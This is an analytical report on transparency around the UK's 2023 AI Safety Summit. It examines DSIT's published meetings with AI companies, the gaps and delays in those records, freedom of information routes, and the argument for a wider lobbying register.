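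Secrecy about the guest list added to the bad feeling. In the week before the summit, Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) reported a delay to its author's freedom of information request about who would attend. DSIT refused to give Byline Times (2023) the names, saying it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far ahead.

In its defence, the government said that the event had to be small and that it had listened to many more people elsewhere. Scully told Parliament that a "small but international discussion" was needed to achieve the summit's objectives, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Clifford also pointed to the size of the venue. He expected a rough split between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society.

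The government and its partners held 24 events for everyone else before the summit, and ministers attended most of them. The British Academy's event on 12 October, for example, included Citizens Advice, the Institute for the Future of Work and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

These events were a real but limited opportunity to be heard. The four official ones all took place after the government had set the objectives and scope, and two also came after the programme. The government's summary says that participants "broadly agreed" with the risks chosen for the summit, but also that the events didn't try to establish whether there was a shared position. It records people raising bias, job losses and disinformation, so the critics' concerns did reach the government.

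Some of those concerns reached the summit. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the agenda covered bias, discrimination and electoral interference as well as misuse. Government researchers showed guests a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class. These topics went beyond the scope paper's two priorities. Pressure from critics may have widened the agenda, or the organisers may have planned it that way from the start.

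Explaining the choice of topic, Clifford said that Sunak had seen in the summer that powerful models already surprised their own makers, and that developers would release far more expensive ones in 2024 without being able to predict what they could do. He rejected the charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that companies had bent the rules in their own favour, saying that the summit had asked large developers, not small firms, to open their models to safety testing. His point about who bears the burden is fair, but he was defending his own work, and large companies can also benefit from rules that they helped to write.

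MPs learned less about how the government chose its civil-society guests. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who appeared with Clifford, called the choice a "judgment" about which organisations should be part of the conversation, and gave no criteria. He also said that reports of a split between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about existential risk were "massively oversold", and that the guest list didn't favour either group.

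The guest list largely supports him on that. It includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which work on present harms, alongside the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which are known for warning about extinction. AI Now attended despite having signed the open letter. It then backed a statement complaining that the summit had invited "only a small subset" of the civil-society groups working on AI (AI Now Institute, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*).

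On workers, the list supports the letter. It doesn't include a single trade union.

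## Finding what the return leaves out

DSIT's meetings table covers five ministers. Some of the most important talks with AI companies before the summit involved other people, whose meetings are listed in another table or not listed at all.

### People whose meetings DSIT didn't publish

Clifford and Black opened formal talks with companies in early September 2023. The ministers' return doesn't cover those talks, and neither do the regular returns for permanent secretaries and special advisers. There appears to be no public list of the companies Clifford and Black met.

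Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that "we have spoken to Microsoft and Google", though he gave no dates. Microsoft had no meeting on AI with DSIT's ministers that quarter. He also said that agreements giving the government access to three leading companies' models were still under negotiation, and were "hugely complex" because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The companies had already agreed not to use the government's test inputs in future models. These negotiations probably mattered more than most of the 90 entries in the table, but the table doesn't show who conducted them or when.

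Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, is a similar case. DSIT (2023), the return for April to June, lists a meeting between Chloe Smith and Hogarth on 29 June "to discuss AI", as if he were an outsider. The next quarter's entries on AI do not name him, and DSIT did not publish his own meetings with companies. After the summit, the former digital minister Matt Warman told PoliticsHome that Clifford and Hogarth had helped to make it a success and to bring in the companies.

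In 2023 the return also left out meetings held by officials below permanent secretary. Emran Mian, who ran DSIT's work on digital technologies, told MPs that the department had relied on "quite a small set of organisations" for technical expertise before the summit. He didn't name them, and DSIT published none of his meetings for that quarter.

Press notices can fill some of these gaps. On 2 June 2023 the UK government published the guest list for an AI roundtable with Smith and Camrose. It includes Clifford, who represented ARIA, and the American data company Palantir. DSIT's entry for the roundtable names 15 companies but not ARIA or Palantir. ARIA is a public body, which explains its absence, but Palantir should have been listed.

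### The other returns for the same quarter

Three other tables for July to September 2023, covering Sunak, Cabinet Office ministers and DSIT's permanent secretary, contain nine entries on AI. The permanent secretary's table also includes Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, who held both of its meetings on AI. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, held all five AI meetings in the Cabinet Office table.

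| Who | Date (2023) | Outside party | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | 27 July | Alphabet Google | AI, digital markets and the Online Safety Bill |
| Angela McLean | 28 July | PwC | AI in the workplace |
| Angela McLean | 4 August | University of Oxford | AI |
| Oliver Dowden | 9 August | Improbable, a London technology company | AI regulation and investment |
| Oliver Dowden | 5 September | Roundtable including National Grid and Lloyds Banking Group | National resilience, security and AI |
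| Rishi Sunak | 6 September | Hoover Institution, an American think tank | UK–US issues and AI safety |
| Oliver Dowden | 12 September | Roundtable including BP and NatWest | National resilience, security and AI |
| Oliver Dowden | 21 September | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | The summit and UK AI policy |
| Oliver Dowden | 27 September | Anthropic | AI and its risks |

Dowden's meeting with Schmidt is the most useful find, because its stated purpose mentions the summit and none of DSIT's 90 entries does. It took place four days before the government published the scope paper, which added loss of control to the summit's subjects. Sunak's conversation with the Hoover Institution about AI safety also took place in the three weeks between the objectives and that paper. DSIT's own meetings don't explain the addition. Either of these two meetings could have influenced it, but the entries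 don't show that anyone raised loss of control.

The tables also show that Anthropic had more access than DSIT's return suggests. It had one-to-one meetings with two Cabinet ministers within a month, Donelan on 29 August and Dowden on 27 September. OpenAI does not appear in any of the three tables or in DSIT's return.

That absence is misleading, as Sunak's meeting of 24 May shows. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) lists DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at a roundtable on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. Smith also attended, but DSIT's return for those months has no entry for her that day and doesn't mention OpenAI. DSIT may have left Sunak's office to declare the meeting.

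OpenAI first appears in DSIT's returns on 9 October, but it had met the Prime Minister and DSIT's own Secretary of State more than four months earlier. This is recorded in a different department's table for an earlier quarter, so someone who read only DSIT's returns might conclude that OpenAI had reached ministers well after its rivals.

Sunak's tables also show that Alphabet was the only corporate group building large models to have one-to-one meetings with him on AI between April and September 2023. He met DeepMind alone on 24 April and its parent company, Alphabet, on 26 May, when they discussed the government's AI white paper and "regulatory guardrails". The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, July to September 2023* adds the meeting of 27 July, bringing the total to three meetings on AI in about three months.

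The special advisers' return is much less helpful because DSIT publishes only advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures. An adviser could have met an AI company every week without any of those meetings being listed.

Other tables may supply the name missing from the entry for Camrose's discussion of AI on 27 September. A text copy of DSIT's table for July to September 2024 has a similar blank in the entry for minister Feryal Clark's meeting on 4 September, which gives the purpose as hearing from Google's UK policy lead. The permanent secretary's table for 2023 also has a blank, in the row for a Google event. The missing name in both is almost certainly Google, so Camrose may well have met Google too.

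### What a freedom of information request can add

None of these tables shows what a company asked for or what a minister promised. To find that out, a reader can request the briefing that officials often prepare before a meeting and the readout, a short note of what people said, that they often write afterwards.

DSIT's *Response* (2025) shows what such a request can produce. In April 2025 someone asked for the papers on five meetings held by Peter Kyle, who had become Secretary of State after the 2024 election. DSIT replied 58 days later with a partial release. It listed five briefings and three readouts, and pointed to a fourth readout it had already published.

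Even the list of documents can add detail to the return. Kyle's entry for 9 July 2024 names only Meta, but the papers identify the person he met as Nick Clegg, the former Deputy Prime Minister who was then a senior Meta executive. For Kyle's roundtable on AI regulation, DSIT listed a briefing on what officials wanted the minister to say, but no readout of what Google, Anthropic and the other guests said in reply.

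DSIT withheld other material on several grounds, including national security, international relations, commercial interests and policymaking. It argued that ministers and companies needed a "safe space" to explore options, and that disclosure could have a "chilling effect" on both. It also said that releasing details of how companies developed their technologies could harm the companies commercially and make them reluctant to deal with the department.

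The policy argument would be weaker for Donelan's meetings in August 2023. DSIT relied on its AI policy still being under discussion in 2025, but the summit is long over. The commercial and security arguments could still apply, especially if Donelan and DeepMind discussed access to the company's models.

DSIT doesn't appear to have published any FOI release on those August meetings. Its *FOI2024-00383* (2024) covers only the summit's cost. A good FOI request would ask for the briefing, readout and attendance list for the meetings with DeepMind on 24 August and Anthropic on 29 August. Naming the documents and dates makes it harder for a department to refuse because the search would take too long.

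Requests can also cover people the returns leave out. In October 2024 DSIT partly answered one about the declared interests of Clifford and the investor Saul Klein. DSIT's *Response* (2024) quotes the requester, who described both men as shareholders in Faculty, an AI company, and cited the department's earlier statement that they had declared all relevant conflicts. Faculty and Clifford both attended the June 2023 roundtable. A similar request could ask for Clifford's calendar from September and October 2023.

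Another public body may hold copies of the same correspondence. In response to a request, the Scottish Government released most of its messages with UK ministers and officials in *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit*. Such requests can show what the UK government told other governments, but they are unlikely to produce a note of Donelan's conversation with DeepMind.

### How late the information came

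DSIT published its ministers' return on 17 January 2024, 109 days after the quarter ended and 76 days after the summit. When the unions and civil-society groups sent their open letter on 30 October, they couldn't look up which companies Donelan had met in August.

Other tables for the quarter came out sooner. DSIT published its permanent secretary's meetings on 14 December, the same day the Cabinet Office (2023) published its ministers' return. DSIT also published the two more recent returns in the table below, DSIT (2025) and DSIT (2026), more quickly.

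| Meetings covered | Quarter | Date on gov.uk | Days after quarter ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT permanent secretary | July–September 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 75 |
| Cabinet Office ministers | July–September 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 75 |
| DSIT ministers | July–September 2023 | 17 January 2024 | 109 |
| DSIT ministers | July–September 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 122 |
| DSIT ministers | July–September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 77 |
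| DSIT ministers | October–December 2025 | 24 March 2026 | 83 |

Some of these dates may be from later corrections, so the real delay could be shorter. Even so, DSIT seems to have become about a month faster. With a delay of 77 days, the return for July to September 2023 would still have come out in mid-December, after the summit.

These dates come from gov.uk, the government's main website. The government's data portal, data.gov.uk, can make the delay look much longer than it was, because DSIT uploaded the July to September 2023 files there on 29 November 2024, more than ten months after publishing them on gov.uk. The portal's record for the travel file shows both dates, and DSIT gives 17 January 2024 as the date of the data itself.

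Sunak's table for April to June 2023 was on gov.uk by 19 October, so the public could read about his meeting with the three companies before the summit. It is unclear whether DSIT's return for those months was also available by then. The data.gov.uk copy dates from 21 November, and DSIT last updated the gov.uk version on 5 December.

### What has changed since 2023

The biggest change is that, from January 2024, DSIT replaced its permanent secretary's table with one for senior officials. DSIT describes the later tables as covering "SCS2+", which means directors and more senior civil servants. Under this rule, many of Mian's meetings before the summit would have been public.

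In DSIT (2024), the first of the new tables, Mian declared 19 meetings between January and March 2024, including meetings with OpenAI and the AI Now Institute on the same day, and with Meta later that month. The stated purpose of all 19 is "Discussion on government digital and technology policy priorities", so the table shows whom Mian met but little about what they discussed. It also leaves out Hogarth, the chair of the AI Safety Institute, despite the extension to officials.

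Later tables are better, though not consistently. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* used one to report that officials had met Google at least eight times in a single quarter, more than any other company, and that they had met Anthropic to discuss AI agents in public services. But DSIT (2025) still gives the purpose of two meetings between one official and Birmingham University as "Catch up".

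Ministers' entries have improved since the Cabinet Office revised its guidance. The stated purpose of Kyle's meeting with Anthropic in August 2024 covered the government's AI action plan, regulation and the work of the AI Safety Institute, while Donelan's entry for the same company had only "AI". The entry for Kyle's meeting with the AI company Cohere in July 2025, in DSIT (2025), is more specific still, mentioning progress under an agreement between Cohere and the UK. But the entry for a meeting that October between Liz Kendall, the next Secretary of State, and the computing company CoreWeave says only "to discuss AI infrastructure".

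The government now publishes gifts and hospitality in a separate monthly register, and DSIT's return for January to March 2025 covers only meetings and overseas travel. The register is quicker, but matching a dinner with a meeting means checking both. The rules for special advisers have changed less. In 2025 DSIT was still publishing only their meetings with senior media figures.

A reorganisation in July 2026 has made it harder to follow AI policy through any one department. It merged DSIT with the business department and moved digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, 2026). The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now works in both the Cabinet Office and the merged department, so anyone repeating this exercise for 2026 will need at least two departments' returns to cover the AI minister alone.

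### The argument for a fuller lobbying register

Critics of the summit wanted to know what the companies had asked for. Abigail Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped organise the open letter, argued in the Byline Times article *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (2023) that technology companies had an interest in the focus on future risks. The return provides no evidence for or against her claim.

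The Good Lobby's *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation* argues that without consistent disclosure it is almost impossible to judge how much large technology companies influence AI rules. The European campaign group regards information about meetings with EU institutions as relatively accessible and criticises the many national governments that keep theirs hidden. The UK publishes ministers' meetings every quarter, so it isn't among the most secretive, but the criticism about consistency applies to it.

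Campaigners including Transparency International UK want a register in which lobbyists themselves record whom they contacted and why. The UK already has a narrower register, created by a 2014 law, which consultant lobbyists must join if they contact ministers or permanent secretaries on behalf of clients. People who lobby for their own employer don't have to, so DeepMind and Anthropic could send staff to see Donelan without registering.

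The government makes the distinction on the grounds that a published meeting with a company already shows whose interests are involved, whereas a meeting with a consultant may not. A wider register would also mean more paperwork for charities and small campaign groups that lobby. The first argument is reasonable if the returns are prompt and complete. But DSIT's return came out after the summit, and its Secretary of State's meeting with three AI companies appeared only in the Prime Minister's table.

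The question became more pressing in September 2026, when it became public that Clifford was joining Anthropic while chairing ARIA, which funds AI research with public money. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the new job "a global lobbying role" and a clear conflict of interest in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Clifford had by then resigned from ARIA, saying he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

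Anthropic was one of the companies the summit was meant to influence. The job Clifford took in 2026 is not evidence that he favoured the company in 2023, but a dated list of his meetings would let outsiders compare its access with its rivals'. A lobbying register would provide that list only if it covered contact with officials and temporary appointees as well as ministers.
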